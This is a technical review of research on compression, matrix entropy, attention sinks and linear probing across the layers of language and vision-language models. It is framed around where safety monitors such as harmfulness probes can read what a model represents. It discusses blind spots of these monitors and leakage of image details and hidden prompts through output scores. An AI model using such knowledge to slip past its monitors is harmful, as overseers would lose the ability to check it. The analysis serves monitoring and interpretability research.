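*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned estimates on both sides of the debate did not measure mutual information. These networks are deterministic, so an input always produces the same hidden states. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost any choice of weights also gives different inputs different states. A layer's information about the input therefore stays constant throughout training. It is 12 bits for the 2017 task and infinite for continuous inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates for the 2017 network rose towards 12 bits and the apparent phases flattened out.

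A binned estimate of mutual information falls when hidden states cluster and more of them share a bin. To study this clustering, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the true mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Its value is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. In one example, a single neuron received four inputs, three with one label and one with the other. Its outputs first moved apart, and then the three with the same label drew together. Four fully separate outputs carry 2 bits, while a cluster of three plus a single separate output carries 0.81 bits.

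The noisy version of the 2017 network also compressed when inputs with the same label clustered. Constraining the weights to keep most neurons away from the ends of their range removed both the clusters and the compression. Accuracy on new inputs was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, which is again evidence against the idea that compression causes good generalisation.

In a wider network for digit recognition, Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each neuron's output into only two bins. Nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had distinct codes at every layer. Yet the representations of images of the same digit had moved closer together in the last two layers. A wide layer can therefore keep inputs distinct while grouping them by label.

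In a language model, the hidden states of prompts with the same likely continuation would similarly move closer together. Suppose the hidden state becomes $(a, 0.01h)$, with $a$ and $h$ as in the earlier example. Coarse bins capture only $a$, so the estimated information falls from 2 bits to 1. A linear probe can still recover $h$ perfectly by putting a large weight on the second coordinate. It fails only if rounding or other variation in that coordinate hides the difference of 0.01.

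### Adaptive bins and exact counts

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) defended part of the original claim in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. Saxe and colleagues had used the same bins for all layers and epochs of a ReLU network, although the largest outputs can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so at some layers nearly all outputs fell into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin held the same number of distinct values.

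With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and the average over 50 networks showed no clear compression phase. Networks with several other unbounded activation functions, including Swish, compressed on average. ReLU networks also compressed on average when training penalized large weights. The result for ReLU alone is therefore weak evidence about language models, many of which, including Llama, use a gated form of Swish. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better performance on new inputs.

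Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained networks in which each neuron could output at most 256 values, so they could count the states. On the 2017 task, the output layer always compressed. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. In a digit-recognition network that had to pass everything through a layer of two neurons, the ReLU layers compressed slightly, but accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% and lost almost no information before the output.

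Both camps were therefore partly right. The compression in the tanh networks was more than an artefact of binning, but it was not a general feature of training. Exact counts showed a loss of information only in very narrow layers or at the output. A language model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so in this respect they resemble the wide networks.

### Depth in a transformer

Transformers also differ from these networks in having a residual stream. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning*, argues that residual connections violate the theory's assumption that each layer receives only the previous layer's output. This is true if "layer" means the update a layer adds to the stream. If it means the residual stream after that update, as in most probing work, the assumption holds.

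Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how the information in hidden states changes with depth in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained a small transformer to predict the next token, collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, and sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. From the first layer to the last, a state's cluster contained less and less information about the current token and more and more about the next one.

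They then trained the same architecture on the same text to fill in masked words. Information about the current token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. Changing the training target alone produced this different pattern. The recovery is possible because attention brings in information from other tokens. The clusters, like bins, capture only coarse differences, so the steady fall in the next-token model means that the current token's identity became less prominent, but it may still have been recoverable.

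### Compression in large language models

In *Learning is Forgetting* (April 2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues extended the two-phase claim to large language models. Binning every neuron would have taken too much memory, so they used an estimator called soft entropy. It scales each hidden state to length one, so only its direction matters, and compares it with 100 randomly chosen directions. A softmax turns the 100 similarities into shares that sum to one, with the largest shares going to the closest directions. The estimator averages these shares over all tokens in a sample and computes the entropy of the result. Dividing by $\log 100$, the largest possible entropy, and averaging over all layers gives $\mathcal{H}(Z)$.

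The same calculation for only those states that share a label $x$, such as every occurrence of the word "bank", gives $\mathcal{H}(Z \mid X = x)$. The estimated information is the difference:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathcal{H}(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,\mathcal{H}(Z \mid X = x).$$

Ideally, $X$ would be all the text up to the current token and $Y$ all the text after it. Long passages rarely occur twice, so Conklin and colleagues used sequences of one to four tokens, and most of their results use single tokens.

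Conklin and colleagues applied this to OLMo2 7B, whose developers released versions saved throughout training, using 10,000 samples of web text. The hidden states first gained information about the text that follows. Then, as prediction error levelled off, they lost information about the current token but kept what they had about the next one. The ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which the researchers call optimality, moved towards 1.

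OLMo2 32B followed a similar path, but the 1B version drifted slowly away from the bound late in training. Pythia 6.9B, which had seen far less text, was still expanding its representations. Finished models from several other families were close to the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that training produces near-optimal compression.

"Near-optimal" is a strong term for this measurement. The true bottleneck curve takes too much computation for large vocabularies, so the measurement uses the straight line $I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z)$ instead, which is generally looser by the paper's own account. That line is a strict limit only when $X$ is the whole preceding text. When $X$ is a single token, the hidden state $Z$ also draws on earlier tokens, so it can in principle contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$.

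Longer sequences have a different problem, which is that they repeat less often in a sample. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, the text before a position and the text after it would each identify the same single hidden state. The two information values would then be equal, and any model would look optimal. Conklin and colleagues consider their four-token estimates noisy because too few sequences repeat, but regard those for up to three tokens as reliable. Sparse data could partly explain why models came closer to the line as sequences grew longer.

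They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Optimality correlated with the average score at $r = 0.52$, and preference information correlated more strongly, at $r = 0.76$. They measured preference information by estimating how much the hidden states revealed about which of two answers to a prompt human raters had preferred. More capable models thus tend to carry more information about human preference, a far more abstract property than the next word.

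This is mildly encouraging for safety tools, but it doesn't measure harmfulness. The preferred answers were often more relevant or correct, so a capable model might separate them by answer quality. Later training on human preferences consistently increased preference information in Llama models and Gemma 3, but showed no clear pattern in earlier Gemma models.

The study also cannot show whether late layers lose information, because its estimates average over all layers and the fall during training could have occurred in any of them. When the labels are single tokens, the lost information is about which word is present, which a safety tool seldom needs. In better-performing models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens just before it. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on context, so this trend could leave harmfulness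 better represented.

The estimator is also coarse. A set of 100 shares can carry at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, per layer, so a fact that shifts the hidden state slightly along one direction among thousands would barely change the estimate.

### Lossy and lossless at once

Conklin and colleagues call language models lossy, while the injectivity theorem implies that hidden states almost surely lose nothing about the prompt. Part of the conflict disappears once we separate losing training text from losing information about the prompt. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares tens of terabytes of training text with a model of some gigabytes. The weights can't store all that text, so training must lose some of it. The theorem instead concerns whether a trained model's hidden states still distinguish the prompts it receives.

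In 2018, Goldfeld and colleagues gave an explanation for small networks that also applies to the measurements on hidden states. Under the theorem's assumptions, training leaves the Shannon information about the prompt unchanged, so soft entropy detects that the hidden states for different tokens come to point in more similar directions. Hidden states that have moved closer together are still different, and search algorithms have recovered complete prompts from them, whereas the fine variations in colour that a JPEG file removes cannot be recovered from the file.

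### What the target is for a general-purpose model

The argument that networks would discard information about harmfulness assumed that the target was the next token. But if a user asks for a summary of a chemistry paper and then asks whether anything in it is dangerous, a fact that mattered little for the summary can determine the second answer. Conklin and colleagues therefore treat all the following text as the target, since during training the prediction errors at later tokens also shape the hidden states of earlier ones.

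In the two-bit example, suppose a share $q$ of conversations contain a later question whose answer is $h$. Keeping $h$ still takes 1 bit, but it now adds $q$ bits of information about the target, so it is worthwhile whenever $\beta > 1/q$. If one conversation in a hundred contains such a question, $\beta$ must exceed 100. Ordinary training does not explicitly penalize retaining input, so even a rarely useful fact can be worth keeping, though limited capacity and penalties on large weights may discourage it indirectly.

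Developers could deliberately train models to compress their representations. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (2025) describes a training method that alternates between memorising and compressing. In GPT-2, it halved the matrix entropy and reduced prediction error by 4.8%. If such methods spread, evidence from today's models about which facts survive may not apply to later models.

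Training after the initial phase also changes the target. Conklin argues in the essay that training a model to produce answers people prefer makes information about what is helpful, accurate or safe relevant, and pushes out information that serves only to continue raw text. By this reasoning, learning to refuse harmful requests makes information about harm relevant at points where it would not be for a model trained only on raw text. The measured rise in preference information in Llama fits this argument, but the claim that training pushes out other information remains a conjecture.

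The target also depends on the layer. Voita and colleagues point out that a token's hidden state is used both to predict the next token and to supply information to later tokens. The last layer's states are used only for prediction, because attention in each layer reads the previous layer's states and no layer follows the last. A follow-up question can still draw on the earlier-layer states of every token in the conversation. If the bottleneck argument is right, the pressure to discard information about harmfulness should therefore be strongest in the last layer's states, where researchers would also have the least reason to probe.

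## Entropy measured layer by layer

Entropy, used here as a measure of compression, is lowest in the middle layers. If training pushed information out of the last layers, we would expect entropy to be lowest there instead. Much of the drop in entropy comes from a single token, usually the least informative one in the prompt.

To compute matrix entropy, one stacks the hidden states of a prompt's tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. More exactly, $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the rows' squared lengths along direction $i$. Dividing each of these by their total gives shares that add up to one, and matrix entropy is the entropy of the shares:

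$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The entropy is zero if all the states lie along one line and reaches its maximum, $\log r$, if they spread evenly over $r$ perpendicular directions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Some papers divide by the maximum so that values run from 0 to 1. Skean and colleagues also compute an entropy for a whole dataset, using a matrix in which each row is the average state of one prompt.

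Matrix entropy is calculated without labels, so it can't measure information about harmfulness or any other label. If a layer multiplied one coordinate of every hidden state by 1,000, matrix entropy would collapse, but the hidden states would carry the same Shannon information about harmfulness, and a linear probe could read just as much of it. Random noise in previously unused directions raises matrix entropy, but it adds no information about harmfulness and may obscure what was already there.

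Skean and colleagues prove that a representation's Shannon information about the input is at most the representation's entropy, which they interpret as the matrix entropy of the dataset. The theorem holds for Shannon entropy, but interpreting that as matrix entropy is only an analogy. Matrix entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of dimensions, which is 8.3 nats for states of 4,096 numbers. If an injective model receives one of a million equally likely prompts, its state contains 13.8 nats of Shannon information about which one it was, so matrix entropy can't be an upper limit on that information.

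### Where the valley appears

Skean and colleagues compared entropy across the layers of several model designs. In Pythia, a family of left-to-right transformers, entropy was much lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. This dip was deeper in larger models, over a range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and it deepened during training. Entropy stayed high at all depths in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions at once. It also varied less across layers in Mamba, which replaces attention with a state that it updates token by token, than in Pythia. An image transformer that predicts patches of a picture in order had a dip like Pythia's. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence in order produces the dip, and they interpret it as an information bottleneck that filters out detail.

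Mamba is a problem for this explanation, since it also learns by predicting the next token. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) also reports that entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, but not in a language model with narrower middle layers. Next-token prediction alone therefore doesn't always produce a valley.

The task results seem to fit the bottleneck interpretation better, since some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The 32 tasks covered classification (ten), judging how similar two sentences are (nine), clustering (six), ranking search results (four) and classifying pairs of texts (three). One classification task, on toxic conversations, is close to a safety question, but the average scores mix it with tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. In Pythia 410M, entropy also correlated strongly with task performance across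 layers. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two curves that bend in the middle of the network will correlate across its layers.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a more mechanical cause in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Within the first few layers, the hidden state of the start-of-text token that opens most prompts grows longer by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Typically, fewer than ten of its numbers account for almost all of the growth, according to the summary of earlier work in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). These numbers stay roughly constant through most of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

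Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school maths problems through six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. Entropy fell at the layer where the size of the first token's vector rose sharply, and layer-to-layer changes in entropy and vector size had a correlation of about −0.9. At the same depth, many attention heads began to put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, so these heads are effectively switched off.

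They also proved that such a long vector must lower the entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the maximum of $\lVert Zv \rVert^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length one. Choosing $v$ to point along the first token's state gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how closely the other states line up with the first, from 0 (all perpendicular to it) to 1 (all on the same line). The squared singular values add up to $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the largest share is therefore at least

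$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}.$$

The entropy is greatest if the remaining $1-p$ spreads evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $Z$, the number of independent directions that the states occupy. This gives the bound

$$S(Z) \le -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1).$$

Suppose the first token's vector has a squared length 99 times the sum of the others' squared lengths, the other vectors are perpendicular to it, and the rank is 101. Then $p = 0.99$, and the three terms in the bound are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046. The entropy is therefore at most about 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of $\log 101 \approx 4.6$ for that rank.

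A prompt of 101 tokens whose states are all perpendicular to one another reaches this bound exactly. The table shows such a prompt as the first token's state grows and then as the other states grow too. The directions of the vectors don't change.

| Stage | Length of first state | Length of each other state | Entropy of all states | Entropy without the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
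| First token grows | 99.5 | 1 | 0.10 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Others grow tenfold | 99.5 | 10 | 3.0 nats | 4.6 nats |

When the first token's vector grows, the other 100 vectors do not change. A probe that reads the last token therefore returns the same score, although the entropy has fallen by 98%.

The vector that dominates the calculation also carries no information about the request if every prompt opens with the same start-of-text token. The first token's state can't depend on later tokens, so at a given layer it is identical for a phishing request and a recipe request. Even when prompts open with different tokens, the vector varies little. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to one layer, after which the first token's state is highly consistent across inputs.

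Whether the jump happens can depend on prompt formatting. In Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found oversized activations when the prompt began with the start-of-text token and none when it didn't. If the mechanism is right, the same harmful request could produce a deep entropy valley in one format and a shallow one in another.

The table simplifies real models, in which the other tokens' states change from layer to layer and attention sinks alter what those states receive. The imbalance also arises differently in Gemma 7B, where the vectors start out long and then all but the first token's shrink. Even so, in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound nearly matched the measured entropy, and it was almost as tight with $\alpha$ set to zero. The first token's length alone was therefore enough to explain most of the valley.

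### Removing the long vector

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP's update to the start-of-text token in Llama 3 8B but kept its updates to all other tokens. The token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors. Entropy remained at about 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. (The paper's text gives these values in bits, but the graph's axis is labelled normalised entropy, on which 0.5 would mean half the maximum.) In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the first token's vector grows in several steps, and they had to delete every step to remove the compression completely.

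This is good evidence that the long vector causes the valley in these models, but it doesn't show whether the valley affects how well a probe works. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not train probes on the altered model, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

An experiment that deletes the update would need careful interpretation, because it would remove the attention sinks along with the compression, and heads that had been idle would start mixing information between tokens. Either effect could change a probe's accuracy. A simpler check leaves the model unchanged and drops the first row of $Z$ before computing the entropy. If most of the valley in the entropy curve disappears, the curve had little to do with the states that a probe reads.

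The mechanism also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, than in the base model Qwen 2.5. They suggest that this training preserves more context, but a modest change in the relative length of one vector could produce the same difference.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

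Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a model's depth into three phases. In roughly the first 20%, attention is diffuse and tokens exchange information widely. From about 20% to 85%, the first token's vector is very long, entropy is low, and attention sinks limit further mixing. In the last 15%, the vectors approach similar lengths, entropy recovers, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it. The boundaries vary between models, and in some the first phase lasts only one layer.

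The recovery comes mainly from the other tokens. The average length of their vectors starts to rise at around 40–60% of depth, while the length of the first token's vector levels off or falls. The ratio between the two drops from over 1,000 to under 10. The last row of the table simulates this change by making the other vectors ten times as long, which raises the entropy from 0.10 to 3.0 nats without changing their directions. A rise in entropy towards the output is therefore not evidence that late layers have restored lost information, which the data processing inequality rules out anyway.

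Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the stream's vectors are expected to grow somewhat longer with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that an update of a given size changes the direction of a late state less than that of an early one, because the late state is a longer vector. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most developers penalise large weights.

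### Do late layers erase?

Late layers might delete features without changing the entropy curve, even though low entropy in the middle layers is not evidence of erasure. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) suggested that late layers do delete features. They removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. From this and other experiments, they inferred that a model works in four stages. It first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features from context, then turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction.

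Lad and colleagues' evidence for the last stage is the presence of suppression neurons, which make particular tokens less likely. These neurons are most common in the final layers, where the MLPs also produce their largest updates. They write that the neurons "may work to delete previously constructed features", but they also mention other possible roles, such as suppressing invalid tokens and adjusting the model's confidence. They identified the neurons by their effect on the logits. A neuron can make "the" less likely without removing information about whether the request was harmful, and they did not test whether such information was removed.

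Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure more directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They computed the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing existing features, a positive value that it is strengthening them, and zero that it is writing new ones. After an early positive phase, the remaining layers in the first half of the network mostly erased existing features, while layers in the second half mostly strengthened them. From the middle onward, the updates were also much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

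This is the opposite of what we would expect if late layers removed information wholesale. But it doesn't rule out selective removal, because the largest components dominate cosine similarity. For example, if the second coordinate of a state $(100, 1)$ encodes harmfulness, adding the update $(10, -1)$ erases that coordinate, even though the cosine similarity between the state and the update is 0.99. Csordás and colleagues warn that the measure can miss new features that a layer writes while strengthening or erasing others.

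They also skipped layers one at a time and measured the effect on the rest of the computation. Layers in the second half mattered as much as earlier ones for predicting the next token. But skipping these later layers at earlier tokens hardly affected the predictions at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit lens readings began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth. So by mid-depth, most of the information that later tokens use from a given token has already reached them, and the remaining layers mainly refine the prediction at that token. These measurements used ten maths problems, so the results may not apply to conversations about harmful requests.

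### One layer, two rankings

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of five models, on four multiple-choice benchmarks and a sentiment dataset. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, then declined. They also read the same layers with the logit lens. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, logit-lens accuracy stayed flat until about 40–60% of depth, then rose towards the end.

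On ARC Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, a linear probe does best in the middle layers, while the same model's unembedding matrix, which training has fitted to the last layer, does best at the end. The probe's decline in the late layers can't show that the answer has left the hidden state, since the unembedding matrix does better over those same layers.

Part of the probes' decline may come from how Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained them. They used the same learning rate and a single pass through the training data for every probe, although the norms of hidden states differ greatly between layers. The same settings can work better at one scale than another, so a fairer comparison would rescale the states or tune the settings for each layer.

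Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, give a less favourable account of the middle layers. They used sets of three sentences to test whether states reflect meaning or wording. In one set, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second says the same in different words, and the third repeats the first almost exactly but puts the motorcycle outside. A layer passes if its states for the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to its state for the third.

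In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, success at separating paraphrases from lookalikes often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later when token states were averaged. With last-token states, success mostly stagnated over the same range. Only later layers separated the two more reliably, but many failures remained when the sentences differed only in an attribute or a relation. Probes for the identity of the current token also did worst around mid-depth. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that both wording and meaning are hard to read at 40–60% of depth, and that clean separation by meaning emerges only after entropy has begun to rise.

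They also ran the kind of embedding tasks that Skean and colleagues had used. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity all dipped at mid-depth and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. This conflicts with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who report a peak at 25–75% depth. The two studies used different models and different selections of tasks, and neither isolates the reason for the disagreement, but both found that the final layer is often not the best.

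The long first vector could account for some of the dip. Rizwan and colleagues average the vectors of all of a prompt's tokens and then compare the directions of the averages. In the table's second stage, two prompts whose other vectors had nothing in common would still have averages with a cosine similarity of 0.99, because both include the same long first vector. Small differences in the other vectors would then determine which prompts count as closest.

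Low entropy can't account for all of the weakening at mid-depth. The probes for token identity, which read one token at a time, also did worse there. Performance dipped similarly in an embedding model with full attention, in which every token can draw on every other, but that model's entropy stayed roughly flat, so low entropy can't explain its dip.

### Placing a probe by the entropy curve

Developers who want to choose which layer to probe from the entropy curve alone get contradictory advice. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, partly because compression starts at layer 11. The probing results of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues support using layers inside the compressed phase, while the results of Rizwan and colleagues support using layers after it.

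The entropy curve is more useful as a warning about measurement. Where entropy is very low, a developer should check whether one token's state vector is far longer than the rest, leave that token out of any average, and rescale the states before training probes. If the dip in entropy then disappears but a harmfulness probe still does badly at those layers, the information may be in a form the probe can't read, or it may not yet have reached the last token from earlier ones.

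When moving a probe to a larger model of the same family, the layer at the same relative depth is a reasonable starting point. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Choosing the final layer still requires labelled prompts, including pairs with similar wording but different meanings. For example, a request to write a phishing email shares most of its words with a request to explain how to recognise one, and entropy measurements cannot show at which layer a probe will tell them apart.

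## Tracing known facts from hidden states to output scores

Matrix entropy can't show which facts a layer keeps. An experimenter can test this more directly by putting known facts into the input, asking a question that needs only a few of them, and probing for the others at each stage on the way to the output. Because the experimenter knows every fact in the input, the probe labels are certain. The experimenter also knows in advance which facts the answer requires, which is not possible with ordinary text because almost anything in a prompt might affect the next word. If a model discards what it doesn't need, as the bottleneck objective rewards, the facts that the question leaves out should disappear first.

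Fedzechkina and colleagues ran this test on vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors that a language model processes alongside text tokens. Pictures suit the test because they contain many facts that are easy to list.

### One question, many facts

Their synthetic pictures came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects each. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. For every object in 2,400 scenes, Fedzechkina and colleagues asked a question such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" and told the model to reply in one word. The object in the question is the target, and everything else is background. They asked an equal number of questions about objects that were not there. They also blurred some of the pictures or added noise, which tends to turn a "yes"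 into a "no". A second set of questions used photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for everyday things such as cats and bicycles.

The three models were Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. The researchers recorded the hidden state after every layer and the final logits, all at the position that produces the answer. They also applied the tuned lens after every layer and kept its scores for "yes" and "no", which gives a trajectory of two numbers per layer. For the top $k$ logits, they chose the $k$ tokens that reached the highest scores anywhere in the training data, so a probe's inputs always came from the same tokens in the same order. With $k = 2$, these tokens are "yes" and "no". They then trained linear probes at each level and tested them on pictures not used to train the probes.

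The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the synthetic pictures. Accuracy is averaged over the eight colours, and the error is the average distance between the predicted and the true number of background objects.

| What the probe reads | Target's colour (accuracy) | Number of background objects (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |
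| Tuned-lens trajectory for "yes" and "no" | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The same, with only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 1.55 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" contain almost no information about colour, but a few dozen logits contain as much as the best hidden state. Recovering the number of background objects takes far more logits, and even several hundred contain slightly less information about it than the hidden state. Results for LLaVA-7B were similar. For Llama-3.2-11B, it took about twice as many logits as layers to get nearly as much information about colour as the hidden state contains.

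The question often names the colour, which makes the colour result less impressive. About 73% of the descriptions were a single adjective and a noun, like "yellow sphere", so a probe could get the colour from the words alone. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore split the results by whether the question mentioned the attribute. Mentioned attributes were easier to read, but a probe could also read unmentioned ones with high accuracy from half as many logits as the model has layers.

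The background objects never appear in the question, so their number is a cleaner test of whether a model keeps information the question doesn't ask about. Another such test, using the photographs, is whether a person is in the picture when the question is about something else. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best hidden state predicted this with 94% accuracy. The top two logits did no better than guessing, while using 13 times as many logits as the model has layers gave 92% accuracy.

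Fedzechkina and colleagues also write that the top two logits predict the noise in a picture with high accuracy, but their own results are weaker. One would hope for high accuracy, since noise changes the answer. On a scale where the baseline error is 1.00, a probe on Qwen's top two logits had an error of 0.78 for the synthetic pictures. The error fell to 0.10 only when the probe also used the logits for the other spellings of "yes" and "no", about a dozen tokens in total.

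### The last layer against the best one

The hidden-state results in the table come from whichever layer did best, so they don't show how well the late layers do. An appendix to the paper compares the layers. The best layer for reading hidden states was consistently an intermediate one, but performance at the last layer was "typically comparable". With the tuned lens, however, predictions from intermediate layers were almost always clearly worse than the final logits.

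This is evidence against heavy loss in the late layers, but the comparison covers only noise and the attributes of the target. It leaves out the background, which the model has the least reason to keep. The logits can fill part of this gap. If $\bar h$ is the normalised final hidden state, the logits are $W_U \bar h$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w^\top (W_U \bar h) = (W_U^\top w)^\top \bar h.$$

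The right-hand side is a linear probe on the final state. A well-trained linear probe on the normalised last layer can therefore read anything that a linear probe can read from the logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the error in counting background objects should be at most about 0.84 at the last layer, compared with 0.60 at the best layer. Accuracy for the person in the photograph should be at least about 92% at the last layer, compared with 94% at the best layer.

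The late layers of this model therefore reduce a linear probe's performance very little when it detects a person, and at most moderately when it counts objects. The same reasoning gives 0.87 against 0.66 for LLaVA-7B and 0.88 against 0.73 for Llama-3.2-11B. Most of the loss in the table comes later, from keeping only a few logits.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use the same linear structure in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. A model's next-token distributions lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so a linear map can compress them without losing information. They trained on compressed distributions from several steps of an answer and reconstructed hidden prompts much more often than earlier methods, in one case raising exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

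*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that, because this last step is linear, information still encoded nonlinearly after the final normalisation can't influence the output. This holds for any single logit, but not for the choice among several tokens. In the earlier example of harmful requests presented as fiction, no linear probe can read harm $h$ from the state $(c, b)$, because $h$ is 1 exactly when $c$ and $b$ differ. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" is $c - b$, the logit for "Unfortunately" is $b - c$, and the logit for "Sure" is always 0.5. If the model picks the highest-scoring token, it refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one. A model may therefore still use information that a linear probe can't read at the last layer.

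### What an outsider can see

Most users and outside auditors never see hidden states, and many commercial interfaces reveal at most the top 20 logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated the top-20 limit by replacing every score outside the top 20 with the lowest visible score. The result for colour then fell to 0.48 (last row of the table), still four times the baseline, while the error in the background count was only slightly lower than with "yes" and "no" alone. Accuracy for a person in the photographs was at most 58% in Qwen3-VL-8B. About 100 labelled queries were enough to train a probe that beat guessing, and improvement levelled off at around 5,000.

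Fedzechkina and colleagues present this as a privacy risk, since the scores for an unrelated answer may reveal sensitive details from an uploaded picture. For an auditor with the same access, it is a limitation, because a hidden danger could easily be something the question doesn't involve. Facts close to the question remain partly readable, but most others do not.

When both readings use the same number of values, the logits are not clearly worse than the tuned-lens trajectory. Using twice as many logits as layers gave 0.85 for colour, compared with 0.62 for the trajectory of "yes" and "no". The logits were somewhat worse on the background count, with an error of 1.27 compared with 1.13 for the trajectory. A developer who can see the whole model gains most by probing the hidden states directly.

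### Facts that the answer needed

A model can also fail to use a fact that the question asks for. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked three larger models (13 to 32 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions about words, charts and page layouts. In every model and task, the best linear probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, and that probe was often on an intermediate layer.

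The design favours the probes, though. They were trained on up to 100,000 labelled examples per task, while the models answered without any. Kawasaki and colleagues also selected questions that a smaller Qwen model got wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from training on the task rather than from information lost on the way to the output.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the correct count through Qwen's layers using pictures in which it conflicts with the familiar count, such as a dog with five legs. At every layer, a small nonlinear probe assigned probabilities to the counts from 1 to 9. When Qwen wrongly gave the familiar count, the probe had often assigned more than 50% probability to the correct count at an intermediate layer where it was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. This was true of 49.8% of such cases for the 3-billion-parameter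 model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the familiar count became more probable than the correct one.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a late change that would mislead a monitor, but it isn't evidence of deletion. The probe's nine probabilities must add up to one, so a stronger signal for four legs lowers the probability of five even if the evidence for five is still in the state. A developer who attached the probe only to the last layers would see the model's eventual answer and miss the earlier conflict.

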